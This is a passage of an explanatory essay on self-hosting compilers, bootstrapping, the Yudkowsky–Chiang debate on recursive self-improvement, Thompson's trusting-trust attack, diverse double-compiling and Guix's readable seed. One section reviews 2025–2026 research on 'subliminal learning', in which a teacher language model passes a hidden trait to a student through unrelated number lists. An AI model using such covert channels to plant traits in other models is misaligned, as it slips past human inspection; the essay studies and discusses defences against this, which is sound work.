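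Progress is slow partly because a compiler has to keep the programmer's method. The copying program must fetch and store 100 numbers however good the compiler is, and the 1957 compiler's output already did little else. *On Proebsting's Law* (2022), a later essay with the same title as Scott's report, quotes Proebsting's suggestion that researchers might do better to work on programmers' productivity. FORTRAN's record supports this, since it cut the cost of a working instruction to about a quarter within its first year or so, whereas a fourfold gain in speed takes 36 years at Proebsting's rate.

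People had to improve the FORTRAN compiler and those that followed, because running a compiler more often would not have produced better methods. In 1957 customers reported faults by telegram, letter and telephone, and the developers traced the errors and posted corrections on punched cards. Frances Allen and John Cocke, both of IBM, did much of the work behind the better optimising compilers of the 1960s. Allen writes that most methods for allocating registers across a whole program remained variants of the FORTRAN approach until 1980, when Gregory Chaitin successfully treated the task as a graph-colouring problem.

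In 1958 Backus foresaw a kind of feedback in which research on "the mechanization of thought processes" would improve automatic programming, and better automatic programming would make larger research programs possible. One of his examples was a geometry theorem prover, which its programmers expected to need about 16,000 machine instructions but at most 4,800 FORTRAN statements. Some of the people writing such programs told him that the task would be virtually impossible in machine code. But researchers had to apply each field's advances to the other themselves.

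The FORTRAN compiler could not benefit from its own output either. Its developers had written it in assembly language, which gives machine instructions short names, so the compiler could not translate its own source code. Corrado Böhm had already independently described a compiler written in the language it translates.

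## Self-hosting compilers and why their self-improvement stops after one round

A self-hosting compiler is written in the language it compiles, so it can translate its own source code. At first it can't do this, because a processor can't run the compiler until something else has translated it. Developers therefore bootstrap it, which means they build it in stages, starting from another compiler or an interpreter.

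If neither exists, a person can do the interpreter's job. Douglas McIlroy of Bell Labs wrote TMG, a tool for writing compilers, on paper, in TMG's own language. He then ran the program by hand, giving it its own text as input. This gave him an assembly-language version, which he typed up and assembled on Ken Thompson's PDP-7.

### Hart and Levin's Lisp compiler

In 1962 Timothy Hart and Michael Levin at MIT had a machine do this work. Their compiler was for Lisp, a language in which programs are nested lists. For example, `(PLUS 2 3)` is both a list of three items and an instruction to add 2 and 3. One Lisp program can therefore take another apart with ordinary list operations. MIT already had an interpreter that ran Lisp programs directly.

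*Robert Brayton (1933-2025) and the first Lisp compiler* (2025) credits the first Lisp compiler to Robert Brayton and Klim Maling, whose work preceded Hart and Levin's. Brayton's compiler was written in assembly language, so it could not compile itself. Hart and Levin claimed only that theirs was the first to compile itself while an interpreter ran it. A compiler for another language, NELIAC, had already bootstrapped itself in 1958, and Olsen's *The First Lisp Compiler* mentions Donald Knuth's RUNCIBLE as a possible rival even to Hart and Levin's narrower claim.

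The compiler Olsen examines has about 300 lines of source code and translates each function in two passes. The first rewrites the function as a simpler list, and the second turns that list into assembly language. The second pass turns `(g 2)`, which applies the function g to the number 2, into one instruction that loads 2 into a register and another that calls g.

The first pass also makes some functions faster. For example, a Lisp function that searches a list might check the first entry and, if it doesn't match, call itself on the rest of the list. The compiler replaces that call with a jump back to the start of the function. The function still gives the same answer, but the machine no longer has to set up a new call for every entry.

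*LISP 1.5 Programmers Manual* (McCarthy, 1985; first published in 1962) describes how the Lisp compiler came to compile itself. Hart and Levin first wrote and debugged it as an ordinary Lisp program run by the interpreter, then had it compile its own functions. For each function, the compiler translated the list definition into assembly language, an assembler turned that into machine code, and the system replaced the list with the machine code. Interpreted and compiled functions could call each other, so the compiler kept working while its own functions were being replaced.

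The job took more than five minutes on an IBM 7090 because the interpreter was still running most of the compiler for most of that time. To avoid repeating it, the developers punched out the finished compiler in assembly language and loaded that version whenever they made a new system tape.

According to McCarthy, compiled programs ran 10 to 100 times as fast as interpreted ones. Hart and Levin's memo gives a typical figure of 40. *What was the first Lisp implementation that could generate machine code* quotes the memo and dates it to between January and October 1962. If the compiler became 40 times faster, compiling it a second time would have taken seconds instead of minutes. But the second run would have applied the same rules to the same 300 lines, so anyone who wanted a better compiler had to edit the list definitions.

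### Building GCC three times

GCC, a free compiler for C and several other languages, goes through a similar process whenever someone builds it in the standard way. GCC's *Makefile Targets*, a page of its manual, describes three builds from the same source code. Let S be that source code, and let C0 be an older compiler already on the computer. If C0(S) stands for the machine code that C0 produces from S, the three builds are

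C1 = C0(S)

C2 = C1(S)

C3 = C2(S)

C1 follows the rules in S, so it applies all the new compiler's optimizations to the programs it translates. But C0, which lacked those optimizations, produced C1's machine code, so C1 itself runs slowly even though the programs it produces are fast. C2 follows the same rules as C1 but runs fast, because C1 translated it.

The timings below are invented. They assume that code produced by the new compiler takes two thirds as long to run as code produced by the old one.

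| Compiler | Produced by | Time it takes to compile S | Running time of a payroll program it compiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| C0 | an earlier build | 8 minutes | 60 seconds |
| C1 | C0 | 15 minutes | 40 seconds |
| C2 | C1 | 10 minutes | 40 seconds |
| C3 | C2 | 10 minutes | 40 seconds |

C0 finishes first because it attempts fewer optimizations. The payroll program improves once, when the developers' new rules replace the old ones, and recompiling the compiler does not improve it further. Compiling S also becomes faster once, from 15 minutes to 10, when the compiler first benefits from its own optimizations. A fourth or fifth build would again take 10 minutes.

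### Why the second and third compilers are identical

Let T(x) be the machine code that the rules in S prescribe for a source text x. The proof needs two assumptions. The first is that S is deterministic, so that T(x) is always the same for the same x. The second is that C0 and C1 both translate S correctly, so that the compilers they produce follow its rules. In symbols, C1(x) = T(x) and C2(x) = T(x) for every x. Then

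C2 = C1(S) = T(S)

C3 = C2(S) = T(S)

so C2 and C3 are identical. The same step shows that C4 and every later build match them too. T(S) is a fixed point, like the quine that prints itself, because running it on S gives T(S) again. C1 usually differs from it, since C0 chose C1's instructions by other rules. Hart and Levin reached the fixed point in one run, because an interpreter that carries out S on the text of S produces T(S) directly, without needing C1.

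T(S) depends only on S, so a different starting compiler should lead to the same result. The Go Blog reported in 2023 that this holds for the Go programming language, where the same source code produces identical compilers and related tools whichever earlier compiler starts the process, including one written in C. Go's developers spent years removing everything else that could affect the output. A compiler that writes the time of day into its output, for instance, breaks the first assumption even if its instructions are correct.

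GCC's builders compare C2 with C3 because a difference normally means that something has gone wrong. C0 may have mistranslated S and left a fault in C1, or S may contain a wrong rule that C1 applied when it compiled the compiler. The check takes little effort and tests the compiler on a large, complicated program. By default, GCC builds C2 without debugging information, which helps programmers trace errors, and C3 with it, then strips it from C3 before the comparison. A mismatch can therefore also mean that requesting this information changed the instructions.

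The comparison can fail in practice. A 2010 bug report for GCC 4.5, *bootstrap failed at Comparing stages 2 and 3*, lists many files that differed between the two builds. The build then stopped with an error.

A match between C2 and C3 does not prove the compiler is correct. Suppose a rule in S translates division by ten wrongly, but the compiler itself never divides by ten. C2 and C3 will still match, and both will miscompile a payroll program that does. A compiler can even pass on a property that is not in its source code.

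The second assumption can also fail in small ways. McCarthy warns that Lisp code using a variable that no function had defined would stop with an error under the interpreter, but might continue with an empty value once compiled. Programmers had to declare certain variables to keep interpreted and compiled code consistent.

### Why an optimizer cannot discover new optimizations

In November 2008, Yudkowsky rejected the idea that an optimizing compiler could keep making itself faster by compiling itself. Such a compiler may change how quickly a program produces its output, but it must not change the output. It does not understand what the program is for, so it has no basis for choosing a better output.

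When a compiler C1 compiles S, the source code of a compiler, it produces a new compiler, C2. If C2 applied an optimization that S does not contain, its output would differ from the machine code S prescribes, which would mean C1 had mistranslated S. A compiler must translate faithfully to be trustworthy, so recompiling it cannot add to its methods. As Yudkowsky put it, the improvements the compiler makes to itself do not improve its ability to improve itself.

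GCC has an optional build that improves the compiler further by using counts of how often each branch of its code runs. It first produces a version that records these counts while compiling GCC. A final build then uses them to arrange the machine code better. In experiments with GCC 3.3 on Intel-type processors, the result compiled C programs about 7% faster. The counts are new information, but a second round would add little because they depend mainly on S and on the code being compiled. A faster compiler given the same code would take almost the same branches.

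### An optimizer that runs out of time

Yudkowsky then found an exception to his argument. Some optimizers might have too many possible changes to search them all, and would apply whatever they had found when time ran out. A faster version could search more of them in the same time and so find further improvements. The optimizer's output would then depend on how fast it ran, which would break the assumption of determinism, and C3 could be better than C2.

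He supposed that the first round makes the optimizer 20% faster, and that the improvement it finds is proportional to the work it does. He called the second assumption unrealistic, but it makes the calculation simple. Let s(n) be the optimizer's speed after n rounds, with s(0) = 1 for the version that nothing has optimized. Every round starts again from the same source code, which would run at speed 1 without optimization, and adds a gain of k for each unit of work the current optimizer can do. Therefore

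s(n+1) = 1 + k s(n)

The feedback gain k is the further improvement that one unit of improvement yields in the next round. With k = 0.2, the first round gives 1 + 0.2 × 1 = 1.2, the second 1 + 0.2 × 1.2 = 1.24, and the third 1 + 0.2 × 1.24 = 1.248. These are Yudkowsky's speedups of 20%, 24% and 24.8%. The rounds add 0.2, 0.04 and 0.008, each one fifth of the addition before it.

To find where the series ends, suppose that the speed has settled at some value L. Another round must leave it unchanged, so L = 1 + kL, which gives

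L = 1/(1 − k)

For k = 0.2 the limit is 1.25, a 25% speedup. Subtracting L = 1 + kL from the formula for s(n+1) gives s(n+1) − L = k(s(n) − L), so each round multiplies the remaining distance to the limit by k. If k is between 0 and 1, that distance shrinks towards zero.

At k = 1, the equation L = 1 + L has no solution, and the speed rises by 1 every round without limit. When k is above 1, each gain is larger than the one before, and growth becomes exponential. The next table gives speeds calculated from the formula.

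| k | After 1 round | After 10 rounds | After 50 rounds | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 0.9 | 1.9 | 6.9 | 9.95 | 10 |
| 1 | 2 | 11 | 51 | none |
| 1.1 | 2.1 | 18.5 | 1,281 | none |

The last three rows are hard to tell apart after one round, so a large first gain is poor evidence that a process will continue. Comparing the second gain with the first, and the third with the second, gives better evidence. Even a k below 1 can allow a great deal of improvement, since k = 0.99 gives a limit of 100.

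In a real optimizer, k would probably fall from round to round, because the easiest improvements tend to come first and the search slows down steeply as it considers longer pieces of code. Any fixed method also needs some minimum amount of work, as the FORTRAN copying program did, so an optimizer that could only make such a method faster would eventually stop improving, even if k started above 1.

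The formula also covers improvements that people make to the source code. Suppose they find a better algorithm that raises the starting speed from 1 to a. The formula becomes s(n+1) = a + k s(n), and the limit becomes a/(1 − k). With k = 0.2, any gain in starting speed is multiplied by 1.25 once the optimizer has finished working on itself. Further gains require people to improve the source code again.

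Yudkowsky made the general point to the economist Robin Hanson using a continuous model. If outsiders improve a system at their own pace, its level y is a function of time, y = F(t). If the system improves itself, its rate of change depends on its current level, dy/dt = F(y). Growth in the second case need not accelerate. If F(y) is always twice y, growth is exponential, but if F never exceeds a fixed number, growth is at most linear. Growth stops if F(y) reaches zero, as it does for an ordinary self-hosting compiler at the fixed point.

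He thought that a mind able to redesign itself with real understanding could improve explosively, and he used compilers to show that applying a program to itself was not enough on its own. His next example was EURISKO, a 1980s program that could edit its own rules but also ran out of improvements.

### Chiang's case against an intelligence explosion

In *Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter* (The New Yorker, 31 March 2021), the science fiction writer Ted Chiang imagines a programmer who has an old compiler and the source code for a much better one. The old compiler turns this source code into CompilerOne, which runs slowly but produces fast programs. CompilerOne then compiles its own source code into CompilerTwo, which both runs fast and produces fast programs. When CompilerTwo compiles the same source code, it only produces another copy of itself, so the improvement stops.

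CompilerOne and CompilerTwo correspond to C1 and C2 in GCC's build. Chiang accepts that compilers have improved greatly since the 1960s but points out that human programmers made all of those improvements. He grants that compilers are very different from AI programs, but considers them a useful precedent for thinking about an intelligence explosion because they generate other programs and often optimize them. He also considers this precedent a reason to doubt that an intelligence explosion will happen.

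Chiang adds that a compiler can optimize better when it has more information about what its programs will do. Halide, for example, is a language used only for image processing, and its compiler can produce code as good as an expert's or better. But nobody can write a Halide compiler in Halide, because the language lacks features that a compiler needs. A general-purpose language has those features, but its compiler must handle any kind of program, so it has more trouble matching expert code. The compilers that come closest to outperforming experts therefore cannot optimize their own code. He saw the same pattern in AI, where the most impressive programs of the time each did one narrow task.

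The point about Halide is correct but holds less well as a general rule, because a specialized tool can improve part of a general one without being able to process its own source code. For instance, if a narrow program found a faster way to sort numbers, people could add that method to every general-purpose compiler. Chiang also wrote before general-purpose language models produced much working software. These models can write both image-processing code and code for training other models, so the split between narrow skill and general scope is less sharp for them than for compilers.

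*Why Computers Probably Will Make Themselves Smarter*, a reply to Chiang, objects that he reasons about AI as if it were human. This may be true of other parts of his essay, but his compiler argument does not depend on any comparison with people. A better reply is that C2 and C3 match because each compiler has to preserve the behaviour that S describes, whereas an AI developer doesn't want a new model to behave exactly like the old one. The new model should correctly answer questions that the old one got wrong and, if it works on AI research, have ideas that the old one did not. Once the successor may behave differently, C3 = T(S) no longer follows from C2 = T(S), so the proof doesn't show how far improvement will go.

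This reply removes an obstacle to self-improvement but doesn't explain where improvements would come from. Suppose GCC's developers dropped the rule and let their compiler alter S in any way. It still could not invent an optimization, because S contains methods for translating programs and none for devising better methods of translation. Most random changes to S would break it. Compilers therefore stop improving themselves for two separate reasons. A rule forbids them to change behaviour, and they can't devise useful changes. Chiang's precedent applies to an AI system only if that system can't devise useful changes either. Compilers can't show whether this is so, because nobody built them to do research.

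Dropping the rule also makes faults harder to detect. GCC's builders know that C3 should match C2, so they can detect a fault by comparing the two files. This comparison is reliable because it checks only that nothing has changed, so it can't show whether a new compiler is better. A system that is free to change its behaviour needs some other check, such as a set of tests, and the tests may miss a harmful change or reward a useless one.

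Self-hosting compilers show that a program can improve itself without being able to keep doing so. C2 is faster than C1, which is self-improvement in a modest sense, but the improvement stops after one round. Anyone who expects a different system to continue therefore has to explain why each round's gain would lead to another. The compiler precedent does not rule out such an explanation, and it gives an estimate of k only for compilers.

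### People and tools as one system

The programmer Tim Tyler thought this debate defined the self-improving system too narrowly. In 2008 comments on Yudkowsky's essays, he argued that computers help people build better computers, editors help them write better editors, and better computers and better editors help produce each other. A compiler on its own reaches a fixed point, but compilers and their developers together have kept improving. Tyler called this an ongoing "technology explosion" and regarded superintelligent machines as its latest stage rather than a break with the past.

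He also objected to treating insight as something a machine either has or lacks. He had worked on refactoring tools, which reorganize source code without changing what it does, and he thought they contained thousands or even millions of small pieces of knowledge about how to modify programs. Programmers had added these over decades, with no sudden jump. He thought machines were gradually acquiring the understanding that Yudkowsky said compilers lacked.

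Another commenter answered that the machines were not writing the code for any of those small steps. If they were, and could do it faster than people, the process would look quite different from the gradual one Tyler described.

Like Tyler, Chiang believes that recursive self-improvement happens, but at the level of human civilization and not in individuals. *Until Its Time Comes*, another response to his essay, quotes this view and mostly agrees with it but rejects his conclusion about computers. Chiang and Tyler disagree about whether a machine could do enough of the work to run that loop by itself. The history of compilers is poor evidence on that question, because until recently people did all the inventing.

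Yudkowsky accepted that people use programming languages to write better ones, but thought the feedback was weak. He supposed that a computer might make someone 10% better at the kinds of work that produce better computers. Hanson found this hard to believe and asked whether an office worker with modern tools was really only 10% more productive than one in the 1950s, even at creating better tools. Yudkowsky replied that computers help far more than that with some tasks, such as difficult calculations, but that only the part of the gain that goes into making better tools counts. He doubted that computer science would be very far behind if nobody had invented the mouse.

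He is probably right about the speed of compilers. Suppose a compiler developer spends 5% of the working day waiting for builds. A compiler that runs twice as fast saves 2.5% of the day, and the developer still has to think of the next optimization, so k is close to zero if speed is the only gain. The language a compiler is written in has probably mattered more. Developers who write a compiler in a high-level language save effort whenever they improve it, much as FORTRAN's users did with their own programs. Brayton's Lisp compiler, written in assembly language, was apparently harder to maintain than the one Hart and Levin wrote in Lisp.

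Nobody in the exchange measured k for people and tools together, and Tyler's long record of progress does not show that k has reached 1. In the formula s(n+1) = a + k s(n), the speed can keep rising with k fixed at 0.2 if people keep raising a. The number of programmers, research spending and the power of computer chips all grew over the same decades, and each would have raised a even if better tools had contributed very little to the next ones.

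## What a compiler passes on that its source code does not show

If every compiler involved translates correctly, the source code of a self-hosting compiler fully determines the finished compiler. But the source code may leave out part of what "correctly" means. In his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Thompson (1984) gave a harmless example from the C compiler, which was itself written in C.

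### A number that disappears from the source

C programmers write some invisible characters as a backslash and a letter, such as `\n` for a new line and `\v` for a vertical tab, which moves a printer down the page. In ASCII, the usual way of representing text as numbers, a vertical tab is 11, so the compiler has to replace each `\v` with 11.

Suppose that a C compiler cannot yet handle `\v`, and a developer adds this line to its source code:

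```c
if (c == 'v') return '\v';
```

The line tells the compiler that a backslash followed by v means a vertical tab. But the existing compiler rejects it, because the line itself contains `\v` and that compiler has no number for it. The developer looks up the number and writes this instead:

```c
if (c == 'v') return 11;
```

The existing compiler accepts this line and produces a new compiler that turns `\v` into 11. The developer installs the new compiler and puts the original line back. This time the line compiles, and the `'\v'` in it becomes 11 in the machine code of the next compiler. The number is now gone from the source code, but every later compiler contains it. Thompson called this "as close to a 'learning' program as I have seen". The technique is also practical, because the same source code works on computers that represent a vertical tab by a different number.

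If the developer had typed 12 by mistake, the final source code would be the same, but every later compiler would turn `\v` into 12, the code that makes a printer start a new page. GCC's comparison of its second and third builds would not reveal the mistake, because both builds would contain 12. This source code therefore has more than one fixed point, and the starting compiler determines which one the builds reach.

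In the same way, an unwanted feature could persist in every later compiler without appearing in the source code. Thompson concluded that no amount of checking source code can protect people from untrusted code.

Some obvious precautions fail. Rebuilding the compiler from clean source code doesn't help if the old compiler is used to do it. Reading the machine code is impractical for a large compiler. Compiling the source code with a different compiler and comparing the two outputs doesn't work either, because two correct compilers normally choose different instructions, and no general method can decide whether two programs behave the same.

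### Compiling twice with an independent compiler

Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, developed a check that avoids this difficulty. Henry Spencer had posted the basic idea in 1998. Let X be the suspect compiler, S its supposed source code, and K an independent compiler for the same language. In the simplest case, X's developers say that they produced it by having the compiler compile itself. The tester then makes two compilations:

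Y1 = K(S)

Y2 = Y1(S)

The last step is to compare Y2 with X, bit by bit.

Y1 and X are almost certainly different files. But as with GCC's builds, the second compilation should produce the same result even with a different starting compiler. So if K works correctly and X came from S, Y2 should match X exactly. Wheeler compares this to a program that prints the result of 2 + 2. Two C compilers will turn it into different machine code, but both versions print 4.

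With the mistaken 12, the files would not match. K turns `\v` into 11, so Y1 and Y2 contain 11 where X contains 12.

The method works only under certain conditions:

- K must translate S correctly, including any non-standard features of the language that S uses.
- K, the computer and the comparison tool must not contain anything hidden that would affect the result. Wheeler recommends a compiler with a separate history, and preferably an older one or one that runs on a different kind of computer.
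- The compiler that S describes must be deterministic, and the tester must know exactly which source code and settings produced X.

K can be slow, produce slow programs, or have faults that do not affect S. If a different compiler produced X, the tester uses that compiler's source code in the first step and S in the second.

Wheeler stated the conditions in formal logic, and an automated theorem prover found three proofs. The first shows that if Y2 and X match, X corresponds to S, provided that K translates its input correctly and S describes a compiler that does the same. Another shows that a compiler nobody has tampered with will always pass, given the other conditions. A mismatch therefore means at least one condition has failed, but it doesn't show which. The remaining proof replaces one of these conditions with others that may be easier to check.

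Wheeler then tried the method on real compilers. With GCC as K, the small C compiler tcc failed the test at first, for two reasons, neither of them malicious. A bug made tcc use longer forms of some instructions than necessary, and tcc left two unused bytes unset when it stored certain numbers. After he made small corrections, the files matched. He also tested two Lisp compilers by Wolfgang Goerigk, one correct and one that Goerigk had deliberately altered. Both could reproduce themselves from the correct source code, but only the correct one passed the test.

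The largest test used Intel's C compiler to check GCC 3.0.4. It failed at first because GCC's build process copied one library from the first build instead of recompiling it. Wheeler found the problem, and once this was corrected, the files were identical. An earlier attempt to check the GCC supplied with Fedora, a version of Linux, failed because Fedora's developers had not recorded in enough detail how they built it.

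These tests show that the method works on a large compiler and detects very small differences. They are weaker evidence about deliberate changes, since only the small Lisp compiler contained one. A match shows only that X corresponds to S, so somebody still has to read S. But a match makes reading S worthwhile again, which counters much of Thompson's pessimism.

### Building everything from a seed that a person can read

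Diverse double-compiling checks an existing compiler, whereas bootstrappable builds avoid inheriting one by building every program from source code, starting with a seed small enough for a person to read. Guix, a system for building and installing Linux software, previously started from about 250 MB of ready-made programs, which were almost impossible to inspect. Guix's *The Full-Source Bootstrap* announced that the system could build more than 22,000 packages from a 357-byte program called hex0.

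By August 2024, the seed's maintainer had cut the version for Intel-type processors further, to 190 bytes, according to Guix's *IRC channel logs* (2024). In October, a developer noted there that only 106 of those bytes are code. The rest is a header that the operating system needs to run the file.

Hex0 reads pairs of hexadecimal digits and writes the byte that each pair represents. One line of its source code is `58 # POP_EAX`. The program turns 58 into a single byte and ignores the rest, which is a comment describing the instruction for human readers. Anyone can check the seed by comparing its bytes with the digits in the text. According to Guix's manual, the developers are willing to count the seed as source code because of this direct match. The seed first rebuilds hex0 from that text.

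Each program in the chain then helps to build a more convenient one:

| Program | What it handles |
|---|---|
| hex0 | Pairs of hexadecimal digits |
| hex1, hex2 | The same digits, plus labels that save people from working out addresses |
| M0 | Short names for machine instructions |
| cc_x86, M2-Planet | Simplified forms of C |
| Mes | Scheme, a dialect of Lisp; it comes with a C compiler written in Scheme |
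| tcc | Most of C |
| GCC 2.95.3, then later versions up to 4.9.4 | Full C, and eventually C++ |

Hex0 contains no number for a vertical tab, so a source file in the chain has to supply it. If that file wrongly gave 12, a reader could find the mistake.

The chain has to pass through old software because newer versions are harder to build. Since 2013, for example, building GCC has required a C++ compiler, so Guix first builds an older GCC that needs only C. The developers admit that the process is incomplete. A ready-made program of about 25 MiB still runs the first builds, and the builds also need an existing Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Developers in the Guix logs discuss another seed, builder-hex0, which starts without a kernel and has about 200 bytes of code in a 512-byte disk image. This seed still relies on the processor, and people still have to read all the source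 code that follows.

### Traits that pass between language models

A language model's behaviour depends mostly on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and nobody can read these the way programmers read source code. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that one model can pass a trait to another through data that seem unrelated to it. They called this subliminal learning.

*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic experiment. Researchers give one copy of a model (the teacher) an instruction such as "You love owls" and ask it to continue lists of numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything except numbers in the right format. They then train another copy of the original model (the student) on the remaining lists, without showing it the instruction. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it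 often names the owl.

The size of the effect depends heavily on the training method. Feng and colleagues trained student models on 25,800 lists from a teacher model that had been prompted to love cats. The students named the cat only 3% of the time when training could change all of their weights, but 87% of the time when it could change only a very small set of added weights, called a LoRA adapter.

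The conclusion of *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) that LoRA adapters cause subliminal learning now looks too strong. Feng and colleagues found that training all the weights can also pass on the trait, though it needs far more data. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) observed the effect in a small model without an adapter.

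However, Nief and colleagues were right that the effect is fragile. One of their student models learned from a teacher model that favored wolves, with the standard opening instruction included in the student's prompt. After training, the student mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers when that instruction was present, but in only 13% when they removed it. The figure before training was 9%.

Cloud and colleagues found no transfer through numbers when the teacher and student came from different starting models. Tang and colleagues found some, but it was much weaker than when the two shared a starting model. They compared each student with controls that had learned from a teacher without the trait. When teacher and student shared a starting model, 97% of students showed a stronger preference than every control, and the median gain among those students was 35.3 percentage points. When the two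 models had started with different random weights and seen their original training data in a different order, only 19% did, with a median gain of 0.8 points.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation. The instruction to love owls shifts the teacher's internal activity in a particular direction, which slightly changes the numbers it produces. Training on those numbers shifts the student's internal activity in a similar direction, and the student comes to prefer owls too. When Blank and colleagues undid the shift in trained students, more than half of the effect disappeared. Another model would connect the same preference with different numbers, so it would learn little from the teacher's lists.

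As with the compiler, inspecting the readable material does not reveal everything that one generation passes to the next. But compilers pass on the number 11 exactly, while student models copy their teachers loosely. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) tested preferences for 30 colours and found that some students acquired a related preference more strongly than the teacher's own.

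Models can also pass on skills in a weaker form. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), researchers trained a teacher model to count letters with 97.6% accuracy, then trained a student model on the teacher's answers to general instructions. The student counted more accurately than a control, which scored 26.6%, but far less accurately than the teacher. A student built on a different model scored 9.5%, almost the same as its control's 9.3%.

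The remedies for compilers do not carry over well to trained models. Diverse double-compiling works because S prescribes one exact file, which an independent compiler can help to reproduce. But two models trained on the same data will normally end up with different weights if they start from different random ones, so a mismatch would not be evidence of a hidden trait. The nearest equivalent of a readable seed would be a model trained only on text that people had written and checked, but developers increasingly use models to write and select training data.

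Using a teacher with a different starting model from the student's prevents most of the transfer through lists of numbers. It is less reliable for ordinary prose, where preferences have passed between model families even after researchers removed explicit mentions of those preferences. Feng and colleagues report that people and language models can often find subtle traces of the preference in such text, so closer reading may help with prose, though it cannot with lists of numbers.

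## Macros, templates and programs that generate compilers

A self-hosting compiler can reproduce itself, but somebody has to write it first. Programmers can automate part of that work through metaprogramming, which means writing programs that produce or change other programs. *The Genesis of Mix* (Sestoft and Søndergaard, 2024) traces the concept, though not the name, to Turing's 1936 paper, because metaprogramming depends on treating programs as data. The six lines of Python that generated a fifth-power function were a small metaprogram. Some languages have metaprogramming built in, so a generator and the code it produces can belong to the same program.

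### Lisp macros

Lisp suits metaprogramming because its programs are lists. A macro is a function that the compiler runs during compilation, on pieces of the code it is compiling. This one, in the modern dialect Common Lisp, adds a command for skipping an action:

```lisp
(defmacro skip-if (test action)
  (list 'if test nil action))
```

A programmer can now write `(skip-if (= d 0) (/ n d))` to divide n by d unless d is zero. The compiler gives the macro the two lists `(= d 0)` and `(/ n d)` without calculating either of them. The macro builds a longer list around them, and the compiler puts that list in place of the original line:

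```lisp
(if (= d 0) nil (/ n d))
```

The new code returns the empty value `nil` if d is zero and divides otherwise. An ordinary function could not do this, because Lisp calculates a function's inputs before calling it. The division by zero would happen first. The macro adds a command that the language lacked, but the macro's author had to specify exactly what code the command turns into.

### Prime numbers in error messages

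A C++ template is a pattern with gaps that the compiler fills in. For example, the compiler can use one sorting template to produce separate code for sorting numbers and for sorting text. A template can also take a number and refer to itself with a smaller number, in which case the compiler has to do arithmetic to work out what code to produce.

Modernes C++'s *Template Metaprogramming* says that C++ template metaprogramming was discovered by accident in 1994, when Erwin Unruh of Siemens showed the C++ standards committee a program that did not compile. The compiler's error messages listed prime numbers.

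DevPath reproduces the program. For each whole number i from 18 down to 2, the compiler fills in a chain of templates that check whether any smaller number above 1 divides i. It then has to compile this line:

```cpp
D<i> d = prim ? 1 : 0;
```

Here `prim` is 1 if i is prime and 0 otherwise, so the line tries to turn a 1 or a 0 into an object of type `D<i>`. Unruh defined that type so that a 0 is acceptable and a 1 is an error. The compiler accepts the line for 4 and 6, but for 17 it prints an error message containing `D<17>`. Current compilers no longer give the same output.

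Unruh's program never ran, so the compiler did all the computing. Veldhuizen later sketched a proof, in *C++ Templates are Turing Complete*, that templates can express any computation, which C++ programmers already believed. He thought a rigorous proof was unlikely because nobody had formally defined how templates behave. If templates are Turing-complete, no general method can tell whether an ideal compiler would ever finish compiling a given C++ program. Real compilers avoid the problem by stopping when templates refer to each other too many levels deep.

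Yacc, a Unix parser generator from the 1970s, takes a language's grammar as a list of rules and produces a C program that recognizes text obeying those rules. This saves compiler developers from writing the parser by hand, but they still write the grammar and the code that runs when the parser matches each rule.

### Partial evaluation

With a macro or a template, a person writes the generator. Partial evaluation can turn an ordinary program into a generator automatically. It means running a program on the part of its input that is already available, to get a smaller program that handles the rest. Jones, Sestoft and Sondergaard (1989), in *Mix*, illustrate it with a function that raises x to the power n:

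```
power(n, x) = 1                    if n = 0
              power(n/2, x)²       if n is even
              x · power(n − 1, x)  if n is odd
```

Suppose that n is always 5 but x will arrive later. A partial evaluator can settle every test of n now and replace each call with the formula it leads to:

power(5, x) = x · power(4, x)

= x · (power(2, x))²

= x · ((power(1, x))²)²

= x · ((x · power(0, x))²)²

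= x · ((x · 1)²)²

= x · (x²)²

The last line is the specialized program. It contains only three multiplications, with no tests or calls, and for x = 2 it gives 2 · 4² = 32. The Python metaprogram needed four multiplications for the same result, and its author had to write code for producing powers, whereas here the author wrote only the power function.

A partial evaluator could also return the program "run power with n set to 5", which is correct but no faster. Kleene's proof of the recursion theorem uses this trick when it builds s(x) by cutting and pasting, so it was clear that partial evaluators could exist. Producing good specialized programs is the hard part, and no perfect method is available. Jones and colleagues cite a result by Jan Heering that no finite set of simplification rules can always make full use of the available input.

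Specializing a program also takes time, so it is worthwhile only if the specialized program runs often enough to save more time than that. The computer scientist Yoshihiko Futamura gave the example x(x² + x + y + 1) + y². If x is always 1, this becomes 1 · (3 + y) + y², which saves one multiplication and two additions each time it is evaluated.

### Futamura's projections

Futamura, who worked at Hitachi, saw in 1971 that partial evaluation could turn an interpreter into a compiler. An interpreter is a program with two inputs, the source program and that program's own input. Here is one for a toy language with two commands:

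```python
def interpreter(program, x):
    for command in program:
        if command == "double":
            x = x * 2
        elif command == "increment":
            x = x + 1
    return x
```

Given the program `["double", "increment", "double"]` and the number 5, it returns 22. If the program is available but x is not, a partial evaluator can carry out the loop and all the comparisons, leaving only the arithmetic:

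```python
def target(x):
    x = x * 2
    x = x + 1
    x = x * 2
    return x
```

This is a translation of the three-command program into Python, so the partial evaluator has done a compiler's job.

To state this generally, let mix be a partial evaluator, and let mix(p, a) be the program it produces from a two-input program p and a first input a. Running that program on the second input, b, must give the same result as running p on both:

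mix(p, a)(b) = p(a, b)

The first projection applies this rule to an interpreter and a source program.

target = mix(interpreter, source)

We can check this by running the target program on some input. By the rule, target(input) = interpreter(source, input), which is the result the source program should give.

Since mix is a program with two inputs, it can also take the place of p. The second projection fixes mix's first input to be the interpreter.

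compiler = mix(mix, interpreter)

By the same rule, compiler(source) = mix(interpreter, source) = target. The result is a separate program that translates any source program in the interpreter's language. For the toy language, a tidy version would look like this:

```python
def compiler(program):
    lines = ["def target(x):"]
    for command in program:
        if command == "double":
            lines.append("    x = x * 2")
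        elif command == "increment":
            lines.append("    x = x + 1")
    lines.append("    return x")
    return "\n".join(lines)
```

The compiler runs the same loop and comparisons as the interpreter, because the source program is available when the compiler runs. It writes out the arithmetic as text instead of performing it, because x will not be available until the target program runs.

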